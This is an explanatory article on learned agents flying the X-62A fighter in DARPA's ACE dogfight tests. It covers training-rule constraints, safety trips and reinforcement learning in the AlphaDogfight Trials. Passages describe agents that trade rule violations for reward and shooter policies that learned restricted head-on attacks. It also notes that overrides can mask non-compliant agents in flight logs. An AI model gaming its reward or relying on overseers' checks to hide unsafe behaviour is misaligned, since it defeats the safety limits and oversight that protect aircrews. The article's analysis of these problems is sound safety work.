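# Training a learned agent to fly a fighter aircraft within safety rules

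## What it means for a learned agent to fly a fighter under training rules

In September 2023 a computer program flew a modified F-16 fighter, the X-62A VISTA, in practice dogfights against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The software that flew the aircraft is called an agent. An agent, usually a neural network, reads the aircraft's state and issues flight commands. It learns its behaviour through machine learning, so engineers don't write out the manoeuvres in advance. When the Air Force and DARPA announced the flights in April 2024, a speaker in their video reported "no violations of the training rules, which codify the airman safety and ethical norms", as quoted in TWZ's *AI Is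 Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

Training rules are the safety rules that military aircrews follow when they practise combat, such as a minimum altitude and a minimum distance between aircraft. A pilot who breaks one commits a violation even if nobody is harmed. Engineers also use "training" to mean adjusting a neural network until it performs well, but "learning" is a less confusing word for that. The claim is that an agent produced by machine learning followed rules written for human aircrews.

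DARPA began ACE in 2019 to develop autonomy that pilots would trust, with the dogfight as its challenge problem, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). This choice follows the order of human training, in which pilots must master close combat before they move on to harder missions, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains. Winning mattered less than establishing a way to test such agents safely, which Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Defense One (2024) was the program's purpose.

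Four teams flew their own agents on the X-62A in December 2022: the companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. "The agent" on the X-62A was therefore a succession of programs, which engineers reprogrammed almost daily during the test periods. The Air Force Test Pilot School owns the aircraft, and the engineering firm Calspan supports its operation. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* also lists Lockheed Martin, Cubic Corporation, two MIT laboratories and a University of Iowa laboratory. At Iowa, test pilots flew small jets with cockpit sensors that recorded their bodily responses, to help judge whether they trusted the agent.

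In April 2026 the school tested enhanced safety rules for keeping agents within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported tests on additional aircraft.

### The dogfight and the limits of the aircraft

A dogfight is air combat within visual range. Each pilot tries to get behind the other aircraft, within gun range but out of its line of fire. Practice fights start from agreed positions. In a defensive start the opponent has the advantage, in an offensive start the pilot under test has it, and in a high-aspect start the two aircraft approach nose to nose.

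Much of the fight comes down to turning, and turning costs lift. The load factor is lift divided by weight, and the pilot feels it as multiples of gravity, or g. In straight and level flight it is 1. In a banked turn only part of the lift points upwards, so the wings must produce more of it to hold the aircraft's height. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the relations for a steady level turn at bank angle $\phi$ and speed $V$:

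$$N_z = \frac{1}{\cos\phi}, \qquad R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

Here $N_z$ is the load factor, $R$ the radius of the turn and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. At 200 metres per second, a pilot who holds 2 g flies a circle about 2.4 kilometres in radius and needs 37 seconds to reverse direction. At 6 g the radius drops below 700 metres and the reversal takes 11 seconds. If two aircraft fly at the same speed, the one that sustains more g turns faster.

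High load factors can overstress the airframe and make the pilot lose consciousness. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, load factors and angles to the airflow within which an aircraft can fly safely. The X-62A's envelope is slightly smaller than a standard F-16's whenever the experimental controls are on. *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001) gives the load factor limits in that mode as +6.8 and −2.44 g. Training rules add further limits. An F-16 can fly at 500 feet, or fifty feet from another F-16, but the rules restrict such flying because people have died doing it in training.

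### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical score. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) gives a small example, in which a simulated F-16 has to fly through a straight tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide and high. At each time step, the agent receives an observation. This can include the state of the aircraft, which is sixteen numbers such as roll, airspeed and position, and the distance to the nearest wall in a grid of directions ahead. The designer decides which of these values to include. The agent then chooses an action, which is a setting for the control stick, rudder and throttle. The simulator calculates where the jet goes next, and the cycle repeats. An episode is one run, which ends when the jet reaches the far end or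 first touches a wall. After a collision, the jet reappears at the start.

The last part of the setup is the reward, a number that scores each step. Users of the tunnel can define their own. If a designer gives one point for every ten metres of progress and subtracts 100 for touching a wall, a full run that never touches a wall earns about 278 points, and a run that ends against the wall at the halfway mark earns 39 (139 minus 100).

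The policy is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it commands. In a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) determines that mapping. At first the weights are random and the jet soon hits something. A learning algorithm compares the scores and shifts the weights so that actions which led to high scores become more likely, then runs more episodes and shifts them again. In symbols, it searches for a policy $\pi$ that makes the expected return as large as possible:

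$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Anything the designer leaves out of that sum has no influence on the result. Under the reward above, a policy that jerks the jet between +8 and −3 g scores as well as a smooth one, provided both reach the end. Hitting the wall also only subtracts points, so a policy that hits it now and then can still outscore a more careful one if it collects enough points elsewhere, which is a concern when the wall stands for a safety rule.

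The ACE agents received the opposing aircraft's state directly from that aircraft, as perhaps fewer than a hundred numbers according to Search. An operational fighter has to estimate its opponent's position from radar and other sensors, which can be noisy or deceived. Keeping a minimum distance is much easier when the agent doesn't have to estimate it, and the agents had this advantage when they achieved their clean record in 2023. The Test Pilot School did not demonstrate agents steering the X-62A towards a target from live infrared data until April 2026.

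### From the agent to the control surfaces

The agent on the X-62A, like a human F-16 pilot, sends requests to a flight control computer, which moves the control surfaces. The F-16's designers gave up natural stability for manoeuvrability, so the aircraft will not settle by itself after a disturbance and the computer has to keep correcting it. Search cites earlier work indicating that an agent in direct control of the surfaces would probably fail, so the ACE agents commanded stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does.

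When an agent pulls hard to tighten a turn, its command goes first to the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), Lockheed Martin's software for hosting other developers' agents. SACS sends the agent the aircraft's state and passes the agent's commands to the aircraft, converting them where necessary. Singletary and colleagues, who connected their own safety program in September 2024, report that SACS converted their commanded load factor into a commanded pitch rate, the speed at which the nose should rise, and passed roll-rate commands through unchanged.

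The commands next pass through the VISTA Simulation System, an unusual feature that lets the jet imitate the handling of other aircraft. Agents send them as if to a simulated model, and a "model following" algorithm helps the real jet reproduce the model's response. AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits Calspan with the simulation system and Lockheed Martin with the algorithm. For the ACE flights, the model was an F-16, like the real jet. Chris Cotting, the Test Pilot School's research director, told Breaking Defense (*Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using*, 2023) that individual airframes vary and a simulated one removes the quirks of this particular jet. Finally, the flight control laws work out how far to deflect the elevator (which pitches the nose), the ailerons (which roll the aircraft) and the rudder (which yaws it), and actuators move them.

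The original F-16 controls remain intact. After the first flight of the upgraded system, Calspan (2022) explained that the simulation software runs alongside the original flight control computer and does not replace it. If the simulation disengages, the jet reverts to being an F-16. This separation was useful decades before learned agents. Thurling and Landers listed the simulation computers as not critical to flight safety, so engineers could change the software and have it ready to fly in under an hour.

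In a typical test, the safety pilot sits in the rear seat and brings the jet to the right height and speed. The person in front loads the aircraft model, the safety pilot engages it, and the person in front then loads an agent from a tablet. A button in the cockpit gives the agent control, and the safety pilot can take it back at any moment.

### Why the task is hard

An agent rewarded for winning has an incentive to fly near the limits. At a given speed, a higher load factor gives a tighter turn, a gun attack requires closing on the other aircraft, and a nose-to-nose pass begins with the two aircraft flying towards each other. This is dangerous for human pilots too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16 and F/A-18 crews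 over a few decades. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent that beat a human pilot in a simulated contest in 2020 had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

Engineers can inspect the rules of a conventional autopilot. They can read a line such as "if the altitude falls below this value, pull up" and test it. A neural network is a long table of weights, and an inspector cannot tell from reading it what the jet will do when an opponent reverses his turn at 15,000 feet. Valpiani described learned systems as "not fully understandable" in the 2024 video and added that neither civil nor military authorities had a route for certifying them in flight-critical roles. Engineers can test a network on a million fights, but they may still miss the one that matters, because the opponent makes his own decisions and nobody can list all the fights in advance.

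The agent also cannot learn by making its worst mistakes in the air. A collision over Edwards could kill the crews of both aircraft and destroy the only X-62A, whereas a collision in Search's tunnel only requires a reset. The agent therefore has to do its crashing in simulation, and the policy then has to work in an aircraft that does not quite match the simulator. After the first flights, Hefron reported "some differences" from the simulated results.

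### A compliant agent and a compliant system

The X-62A team first had to turn written rules into constraints, which are conditions a computer can check against the aircraft's state, and then built those constraints into the agent's learning. The Defense Department's programme update, quoted by DefenseScoop, mentions methods to "train and test AI agent compliance" with flight envelope limits, collision avoidance and combat training rules. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes the next steps as simulation, tests with real aircraft hardware, and only then supervised flight. It lists "near-zero safety violations" as a priority, which is a sensible engineering target but weaker than zero.

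Two more protections applied in the air. The X-62A has "safety trips", automatic monitors that disengage the experimental controls when the aircraft approaches a limit, stabilise it and hand it to the safety pilot. This arrangement is generally called run time assurance. The safety pilot is the last layer of protection. When AFRL flew a learned agent on the uncrewed XQ-58A, it used a "multi-layer safety framework" but had no safety pilot on board.

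Constraints, learning and pre-flight checks all shape the agent or decide whether it flies, while the trips and the safety pilot act on the aircraft, whatever the agent commands. A clean record therefore doesn't establish that the agent itself is compliant. If an agent dives towards the minimum altitude and an override levels the jet 200 feet above it, the log shows no violation, even though the agent alone would have broken the rule. The system of agent, override and pilot is compliant as long as some part of it steps in soon enough, whereas a compliant agent is one whose own commands satisfy the constraints in the situations it will encounter.

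Accounts of the X-62A do not always distinguish the agents from the safety trips. TWZ describes the trips as part of the agents. The Air Current reports that the trip system was proven in the late 1990s, long before any learned agent was installed, and that the 2022 upgrade left it unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the same outlet that the trips allowed the team to hand the jet to "completely unproven robots" at low risk, which fits the second description better. His statement is a strong argument for the trip system but is not evidence about the agents, because the trips are meant to work with a bad agent too.

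We can credit the agent with the record only if we know how often something else intervened. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to use their disengage switch during the dogfights, which rules out one kind of intervention. Kohler doesn't give a count of automatic trips, and even that count would need careful interpretation, since a trip on load factor can occur when no training rule has been broken. Minimum distance also depends on both aircraft, and the human pilot in the other F-16 was flying under training rules too, so that pilot deserves some of the credit for the separation.

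## Turning training rules into constraints a computer can check

Training rules are written in ordinary language for pilots, and they must be translated into formulas before a computer can check them. The rules are public, and most of those that matter in a dogfight are in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), also known as AFMAN 11-214. The Air Force published it in November 2022, a month before learned agents first flew the X-62A. The Air Force's operating manual for F-16 pilots, *AFMAN11-2F-16V3* (2026), still refers to AFMAN 11-214 for air-to-air procedures.

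### What the rules require

Two aircraft manoeuvring against each other must stay at least 500 feet apart, measured in a straight line. The minimum rises to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather, for students in basic training and around bombers, tankers and transports.

For a fight without special restrictions on manoeuvre, the floor is 5,000 feet above the ground. Pilots may fight lower, in some cases down to 300 feet, but then they may not roll or make exaggerated climbs and dives. These lower fights normally end once the defender has turned 180 degrees. Below 5,000 feet, the steepest permitted dive in degrees is one percent of the height in feet, up to a maximum of 45. A jet at 3,000 feet may therefore point its nose at most 30 degrees down.

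Crews must also stay inside their designated airspace, and controllers warn a fighter when it comes within three nautical miles of the edge. An attacker within 9,000 feet of its target must break off a gun attack if the aspect angle exceeds 135 degrees. Aspect angle is measured from the target's tail, so it is 0 degrees when the attacker is directly behind the target and 180 degrees when the attacker is directly in front. The rule therefore bans gun attacks within that range on an aircraft flying roughly toward the attacker.

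Limits on the aircraft come from its manuals. F-16 pilots may not push into negative g to dodge gunfire, must stay above 350 knots when fighting at low altitude, and must avoid abrupt control inputs below 150 knots in the two-seat D-model. A pilot who exceeds the load factor limit must abandon the mission and land as soon as practical, even if the jet seems fine.

The last kind of rule covers when to stop the fight. "Knock it off" is a radio call that stops all manoeuvring, and the U.S. Air Force requires it when, for example, a dangerous situation is developing or an aircraft from outside the exercise enters the area. A milder call, "terminate", stops one engagement within a larger exercise.

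The Defense Department's update on the ACE flights, as quoted by DefenseScoop, lists types of rules but gives no thresholds. It puts flight envelope protection and collision avoidance under "safety requirements", and training rules, weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire" under "ethical requirements". This division is odd because a minimum altitude is a training rule, and its main purpose is to keep aircraft from hitting the ground.

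Shield AI's "knock-it-off" criteria for its X-62A agents included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, both double the basic values in AFMAN 11-214. The company doesn't specify whether the altitude is measured from the ground or from sea level, which matters at Edwards because the ground there is about 2,300 feet above sea level. A 10,000-foot minimum isn't unusual for training. The U.S. Navy training manual *Air Combat Maneuvering* sets the same minimum, measured from the ground.

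### From a rule to a function

Engineers commonly write a constraint as a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$, which consists of the positions, speeds and attitudes of the aircraft and anything else the rule depends on. They choose $h$ to be zero or positive when the aircraft keeps the rule and negative when the aircraft breaks it. For the altitude floor, $h$ is the height above the ground in feet minus 5,000, so at 5,200 feet $h$ is 200, a margin of 200 feet.

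The table turns the rules above into constraints a computer can check. It uses the Air Force's values and, for load factor, the X-62A limits that Thurling and Landers give.

| Rule | $h(x)$ | What the computer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | $\min(6.8 - N_z,\ N_z + 2.44)$ | Load factor $N_z$ |
| Altitude floor | $z - 5000$ | Height above the ground $z$, in feet |
| Dive angle below 5,000 feet | $\min(45,\ z/100) - \gamma$ | Height and dive angle $\gamma$, in degrees |
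| Separation | $\rho - 500$ | Distance between the aircraft $\rho$, in feet |
| Airspace boundary | $b$ | Distance to the nearest edge $b$, negative outside the area |
| Head-on gun attack | $\max(135 - \alpha,\ \rho - 9000)$ | Distance and the target's aspect angle $\alpha$, in degrees |

The gun rule applies only while the agent is attacking with the gun. The shot is legal if the target isn't head-on or is still far away. The rule uses a maximum because meeting either condition is enough.

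The two weapons requirements from the ACE update work in a similar way. The update doesn't define a weapons engagement zone, but pilots generally use the term for the region in which a weapon can hit its target. If a gun is effective between distances $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ and within an angle $\theta_{\max}$ of the nose, then

$$h_{\text{zone}} = \min(\rho - \rho_1,\ \rho_2 - \rho,\ \theta_{\max} - \theta)$$

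where $\theta$ is the angle between the nose and the target. The agent may fire only while this is non-negative. For a clear line of fire, the computer takes every aircraft other than the target, finds its angle from the gun line, and checks that the smallest of those angles exceeds some safe value. The formula is easy, but the computer has to know where every other aircraft is, including any that do not share their position. With only two aircraft in the fight, there is nothing to check unless an outsider strays in.

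To enforce several rules at once, the engineer takes the smallest of their functions:

$$h(x) = \min\{h_1(x),\ h_2(x),\ \ldots,\ h_n(x)\}$$

If the smallest constraint value is non-negative then they all are, so one number is enough to check every rule. The minimum acts as "and" and the maximum as "or", and an engineer can nest them to build more complicated rules.

Which margin is smallest depends on the units. Suppose a jet is 5,200 feet above the ground, 900 feet from its opponent and pulling 6.5 g, with margins of 200 feet, 400 feet and 0.3 g. The smallest number is 0.3, which makes load factor look like the most pressing problem, but only because g values are small numbers. If the engineer divides the distance margins by 1,000 feet and the load factor margin by 1 g, the margins become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the altitude floor becomes the most pressing. Scaling changes which rule an agent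 will treat as urgent, but not whether a rule is violated, because it never changes a margin's sign. The manual contains no guidance on choosing the scale.

### Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour

All the functions so far depend only on the present moment, which isn't enough for fast aircraft. In a video that DefenseScoop quotes, Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, deputy commandant of the Test Pilot School, said that in the nose-to-nose engagements "we got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". Defense News reports 1,200 mph as the speed of the jets, but it is more likely the closing speed, with each jet flying at about 600 mph. At 1,200 mph, even a 6 g level turn has a radius of about five kilometres, which would be unusually wide for a dogfight.

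Assume that it is, and imagine that from 2,000 feet the jets had kept flying straight at each other. A closing speed of 1,200 mph is 1,760 feet per second. Under Shield AI's limit of 1,000 feet, they have 1,000 feet left to use up, and that takes

$$\frac{2000 - 1000}{1760} \approx 0.57 \text{ seconds}$$

At the start of that interval the violation is already unavoidable, even though the separation function is still $2000 - 1000 = 1000$. A jet pulling 6 g sideways moves only about 30 feet in 0.57 seconds. To pass 1,000 feet clear of the other jet, it would have to start a 6 g turn when the two are roughly 5,600 feet apart, and even farther apart if we count the time it takes to roll into the turn.

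The remedy is to apply the limit to where the aircraft are going. If $r$ is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and $v$ is their relative velocity, then a simple predictive version of the rule is

$$h_{\text{pred}}(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} \lVert r + \tau v \rVert - 1000$$

This function projects both aircraft forward in straight lines for $T$ seconds and takes the smallest distance between them. In the head-on case that distance is zero, so the function equals −1,000 and the alarm goes off. If one jet is shifted so that the paths are 1,200 feet apart, with the present distance still 2,000 feet, the jets will pass with 200 feet to spare and the function equals +200. The original rule gives +1,000 in both cases.

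The altitude floor has the same problem. A jet in a 45-degree dive at 600 mph loses about 1,200 feet while levelling out at 6.8 g. If it is at 6,000 feet, it is still 1,000 feet above the floor and within the rules, but it will have to break either the floor or the load factor limit.

Rules for human pilots already include some prediction, though not as a formula. The dive-angle rule gets stricter as the ground gets closer. At a closing speed of 1,760 feet per second, the 9,000-foot limit on head-on gun attacks gives the pilots about five seconds before they meet. Pilots attacking an F-22 must end the attack by 1,000 feet to protect a 500-foot bubble.

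Shield AI describes adding a rule of this kind after flying. Pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to range. The engineers built it into the agent's learning, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety, though it gives no figures. It doesn't publish the formula either, but a natural way to write such a rule is

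$$h_{\text{close}} = \sqrt{2a(\rho - \rho_{\min})} - v_c$$

where $v_c$ is the closing speed, $\rho_{\min}$ is the minimum separation and $a$ is how quickly the attacker can shed closing speed. The square root is the fastest closing speed from which the attacker can still match the target's speed before reaching the limit. With $a$ at 10 feet per second squared and a 1,000-foot limit, the attacker may close at 200 feet per second from 3,000 feet away, but only at 100 from 1,500.

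### Rules about sequence and duration

Some rules can't be checked from a single snapshot, even with good prediction. For example, whether a pilot obeyed a "knock it off" call depends on what he did afterwards. Pilots who hear the call must acknowledge it, stop manoeuvring, separate their flight paths, go to a safe altitude and wait for verbal clearance before starting again.

Temporal logic is a way to write such rules precisely. It adds a few symbols for time to ordinary logic. $\Box$ means "at every moment from now on" and $\Diamond$ means "at some moment from now on". A subscript sets a deadline, so $\Diamond_{[0,2]}$ means "at some moment in the next two seconds". The floor becomes $\Box(z \ge 5000)$. For the knock-it-off rule, let $k$ stand for "the call comes", $m$ for "the jet is manoeuvring tactically" and $c$ for "the flight lead gives clearance":

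$$\Box\big(k \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,2]}(\neg m\ \mathsf{W}\ c)\big)$$

The formula requires the jet to stop manoeuvring within two seconds whenever the call comes, and not to start again until it has clearance. The operator $\mathsf{W}$ is a "weak until", so clearance need never come, and a jet that stops and never manoeuvres again still satisfies the rule. The two-second limit is invented for this example, because a computer needs a number to check the rule. The manual gives no deadline, since a human pilot knows what "stop" means.

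AFMAN 11-214 contains a few deadlines. For example, people on the ground who simulate laser threats may not engage a manned aircraft for more than three seconds at a time. If $l$ means "the laser is on the aircraft", the rule is $\Box(l \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,3]} \neg l)$.

An engineer can sometimes avoid temporal logic by storing the relevant history in the state. The 180-degree limit in low-altitude fights depends on how far the defender has turned since the attack began. A program that keeps a running total $\psi$ of that turn can use $h = 180 - \psi$ like any other constraint. The program also has to store the lowest aircraft's altitude at the first merge, when the opponents first pass each other, because that altitude determines which manoeuvring rules apply to the fight.

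Temporal logic can also be applied to the functions in the table. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, and "eventually" becomes a maximum over time. An engineer can therefore reduce a whole flight to one number, its smallest margin on any rule. The flight has no violations when that number is at least zero.

### What resists translation

Several rules depend on what the other pilot is about to do. When two aircraft approach head-on, each must pass to the right, unless this would make their paths cross. The aircraft with the higher nose should try to pass above the other. The U.S. Navy tells its pilots to "maintain the established trend" in a head-on pass. To check these rules, a computer has to predict the other aircraft's path, which depends on how the other pilot interprets the same situation.

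Predictions of the opponent's path quickly get worse with distance. At 9,000 feet and the closing speed above, an opponent pulling 6 g can shift his path by more than 2,000 feet before the aircraft meet, which makes the straight-line formula nearly useless. The engineer could instead check every turn the opponent might make, which would be very safe but would forbid a lot of ordinary dogfighting. The U.S. Air Force leans towards caution, requiring crews to assume that their adversaries do not see them and may manoeuvre unpredictably. Human pilots can still fight at close range under that assumption because they keep watching each other and adjusting, whereas a constraint on an agent has to fix the degree of caution in advance.

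Other rules call for judgement. A crew must call "knock it off" if it loses situational awareness, meaning it no longer has an accurate picture of what is around it. An engineer can substitute a condition that a computer can check, such as half a second passing without an update on the opponent's position. This check would catch a broken data link but miss an agent that receives perfect data and responds to it badly, which is arguably the case people worry about most.

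Compliance with AFMAN 11-214 is mandatory, but it "does not preclude sound aircrew judgement" in situations the manual doesn't clearly define. A function $h(x)$ has no equivalent clause, because it returns a number for every state, including states its designers never considered, and the computer acts on that number.

Measurement error is a more ordinary obstacle. Suppose the estimate of separation has random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 feet. To be 99.9 percent sure that the true distance is at least 1,000 feet, the agent has to keep the measured distance above about 1,155 feet. Delay adds more error. At 1,760 feet per second, a position that is a tenth of a second old is wrong by 176 feet. The engineer can add a margin to cover both, but a larger margin leaves the agent less space to fight in. The same errors also affect the flight log. Two jets that pass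 1,010 feet apart may be logged at 990 feet and counted as a violation, and a real violation can just as easily be logged as a safe pass.

Finally, rules can conflict. If two rules set different limits on the same quantity, the Air Force applies the stricter one, which is easy to program. That doesn't help when the rules limit different quantities. For example, a jet may be 100 feet above the floor with an opponent descending on it, and going down may be the only way to keep 1,000 feet of separation. The jet hasn't broken either rule yet, but no available command will keep it within both. The combined function will turn negative whatever the agent does, and taking the minimum doesn't determine which rule to break.

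A human pilot would readily descend through the floor to avoid the other aircraft, because there are 5,000 feet of air below the floor and the other aircraft is close. But the engineer can't simply rank separation above altitude, because in a fight at 300 feet the jet could then fly into the ground. It is better to split the altitude rule in two, so that avoiding the ground and avoiding the other aircraft come first and the buffers around them come second. It is better still to stay out of such conflicts, which again means acting early on a prediction.

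### Who decides what counts as a violation

Engineers treat some requirements as hard limits, which the aircraft must satisfy at every moment, and others as preferences, where more is better and the agent may trade one against another. Shield AI wanted its agents to win more than 90 percent of the fights they began with the advantage, lose fewer than 10 percent of defensive ones, and fly smoothly. An agent may reasonably give up some smoothness for a better shot, but it shouldn't give up separation. If the only penalty for breaking a hard limit is lost points, as it was for touching the wall in Search's tunnel, the agent can trade that limit away like a preference.

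The manual also mixes limits with preferences. The 500-foot minimum is a strict requirement, but a pilot with the higher nose only has to "attempt" to pass above the opponent, and only if the aircraft has enough energy. Someone has to separate the two kinds of rules before an agent can learn from them.

For human aircrews, it is clear who sets the limits and who can relax them. Most requirements in AFMAN 11-214 carry a tier number that determines who may waive them. A few have no number, including the 5,000-foot floor for unrestricted fights, and a unit has to ask the director of operations at Air Combat Command to waive those. The UK government's *Air Combat Manoeuvring, Basic Fighter Manoeuvres and Basic Helicopter Manoeuvres* expects "duty holders", the people accountable for the safety of military flying, to issue orders setting the minimum height, the minimum separation and the manoeuvring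 limits.

Translating these rules into constraints requires decisions that the manuals don't cover. Someone has to choose how many seconds count as stopping, how far ahead to predict, how much measurement error to allow for, and which rule gives way when two rules conflict. These choices can determine whether a given flight contains a violation.

The services also respond differently to a broken limit. In the U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering*, any violation of the training rules is a reason to call "knock it off". In the Air Force, if safety is not compromised, a pilot who drops below the minimum altitude or comes inside the minimum range calls "terminate", the milder of the two calls.

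Even simple thresholds can give different results depending on whose rule is used. An agent that passes 700 feet from another jet in daylight complies with the Air Force's basic 500-foot rule but breaks Shield AI's 1,000-foot rule. Two engineers with the same flight data could therefore correctly report different results, one finding no violations and the other finding one.

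## How combat agents learn in simulation, and the rules they first ignored

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials were a contest between simulated F-16s, held in 2019 and 2020 as a precursor to the ACE flights. The only safety rule the contest enforced was a minimum altitude. It had no rule about the distance between aircraft or the angle of a gun attack. The winning agent beat an experienced fighter pilot, largely with head-on attacks that the rules of practice combat restrict.

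### One learning run, step by step

A learning run starts with a flight model, which calculates how the simulated aircraft responds to its controls. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) used JSBSim, an open-source model in which an F-16 can move along three axes and rotate about three. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how APL built an arena around JSBSim where two agents could fight much faster than real time.

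*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* describes the design of Lockheed Martin's agent, which finished second. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received its own height, attitude, speed, fuel and control positions, along with the opponent's height, attitude and velocity. It also received the change in many of these values over the previous fifth of a second. The simulator added no sensor noise. The agent then set the flight control system's aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs.

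In place of a gun, each aircraft had a narrow cone projecting from its nose. An opponent lost health whenever it was within one degree of the nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

where $d$ is the distance in feet. An attacker at 1,000 feet therefore did twice as much damage per second as one at 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it went below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck". If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

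An untrained agent almost never gets an opponent inside such a narrow cone, so it has almost nothing to learn from if damage is the only reward. Developers get round this with reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for behaviour they expect to lead to success, such as pointing the nose closer to the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages behaviour nobody intended. It also limits what the agent can discover, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. APL relied on curriculum learning for its own agents, which start with an easier task and move by stages to the full fight.

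The last step is to adjust the policy. Lockheed Martin did this with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains two kinds of neural network together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The computer stores the state, action, reward and next state from each step in a memory with room for five million steps, then repeatedly draws 256 of them. For each one it compares the critic's estimate with

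$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent actually received, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The algorithm changes the critic's weights to shrink the squared difference, and then changes the actor's weights so that actions with high estimates become more likely.

The word "soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

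$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. When one action is clearly best, random choices lose more reward than the bonus adds, so the policy settles on that action. When several actions look equally good, the agent keeps trying all of them and may find a manoeuvre it would otherwise have missed.

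### Lockheed Martin's hierarchy

Lockheed Martin trained three fighting policies and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. The control-zone policy learned to get behind the opponent, into the region where no defensive manoeuvre can shake off the attacker. The two shooter policies learned to put the opponent in the cone from any direction. The aggressive shooter earned a larger reward for hits at close range, while the conservative shooter's reward for a hit did not depend on range, as long as the hit was within effective range.

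The table shows the effect of these rewards in three positions. It gives the reward per step for position and aim alone, calculated from the published formulas.

| Position of the two aircraft | Control-zone policy | Shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent directly behind, pointing at the opponent | +1 | 0 |
| Nose to nose | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent directly behind, pointing at the agent | −1 | −1 |

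The best possible value for the shooters is 0. The control-zone policy is penalized as much for a nose-to-nose position as for having an opponent on its tail, but a shooter isn't penalized for being nose to nose. As the developers expected, the shooters learned to attack head on.

All the policies also earned points for each step with the opponent in the cone, lost points when the opponent had them in its own, and lost up to 4 points per step for flying too low. The altitude penalty began at around 1,300 feet, to keep the jet clear of the hard deck. But the selector earned 5 points for each step with the opponent in the cone, so it still gained about 1 point by taking a shot at 1,200 feet, despite the penalty.

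Only the control-zone policy had a penalty for getting too close. The penalty applied only when the agent was behind its opponent, and was meant to stop it from overshooting. None of the rewards penalised a near miss between two aircraft flying at each other.

Each fighting policy took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week. The developers froze the fighting policies before training the selector so that the behaviours it chose among would stay the same while it learned. The hierarchy also made the agent give more weight to later rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99 per step at both levels, but the fighting policies take 50 steps a second and the selector takes only ten. A reward ten seconds away therefore counts for less than 1 percent of an immediate one in a fighting policy, but 37 percent in the selector.

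The developers tested 13 versions of the agent in 300 fights each, against one of its early versions and the two shooters on their own. The first version won 157 and lost 105. The version they entered in the final won 191, lost 57 and drew the rest, and none of its losses came from hitting the hard deck.

The same network, given the same inputs, unexpectedly produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. At 50 commands a second, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The developers suspected that rounding was the cause, so they cut off the later decimal places during learning.

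### Self-play and opponent leagues

An agent that always fights the same opponent learns that opponent's weaknesses and may lose to everyone else. In self-play, the agent fights copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. APL's software stored past versions of the agent for the newest version to fight. Once the newest version won often enough, the software stored a copy of it too. The software chose more skilled opponents more often, estimating their skill with the Elo ratings used in chess.

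The simplest form of self-play, in which the agent always fights its latest version, often goes wrong. An agent can learn a tactic that beats its current opponent but forget how to beat older ones, so the two sides cycle through the same tactics, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard remedies. Fictitious self-play draws opponents from the agent's whole history, but this wastes time on opponents that are far too weak or too strong. Prioritised fictitious self-play draws challenging opponents more often. Lockheed Martin did something similar, supplementing self-play with thirty opponents that each had a 0.2 to 11.7 percent chance of being chosen next.

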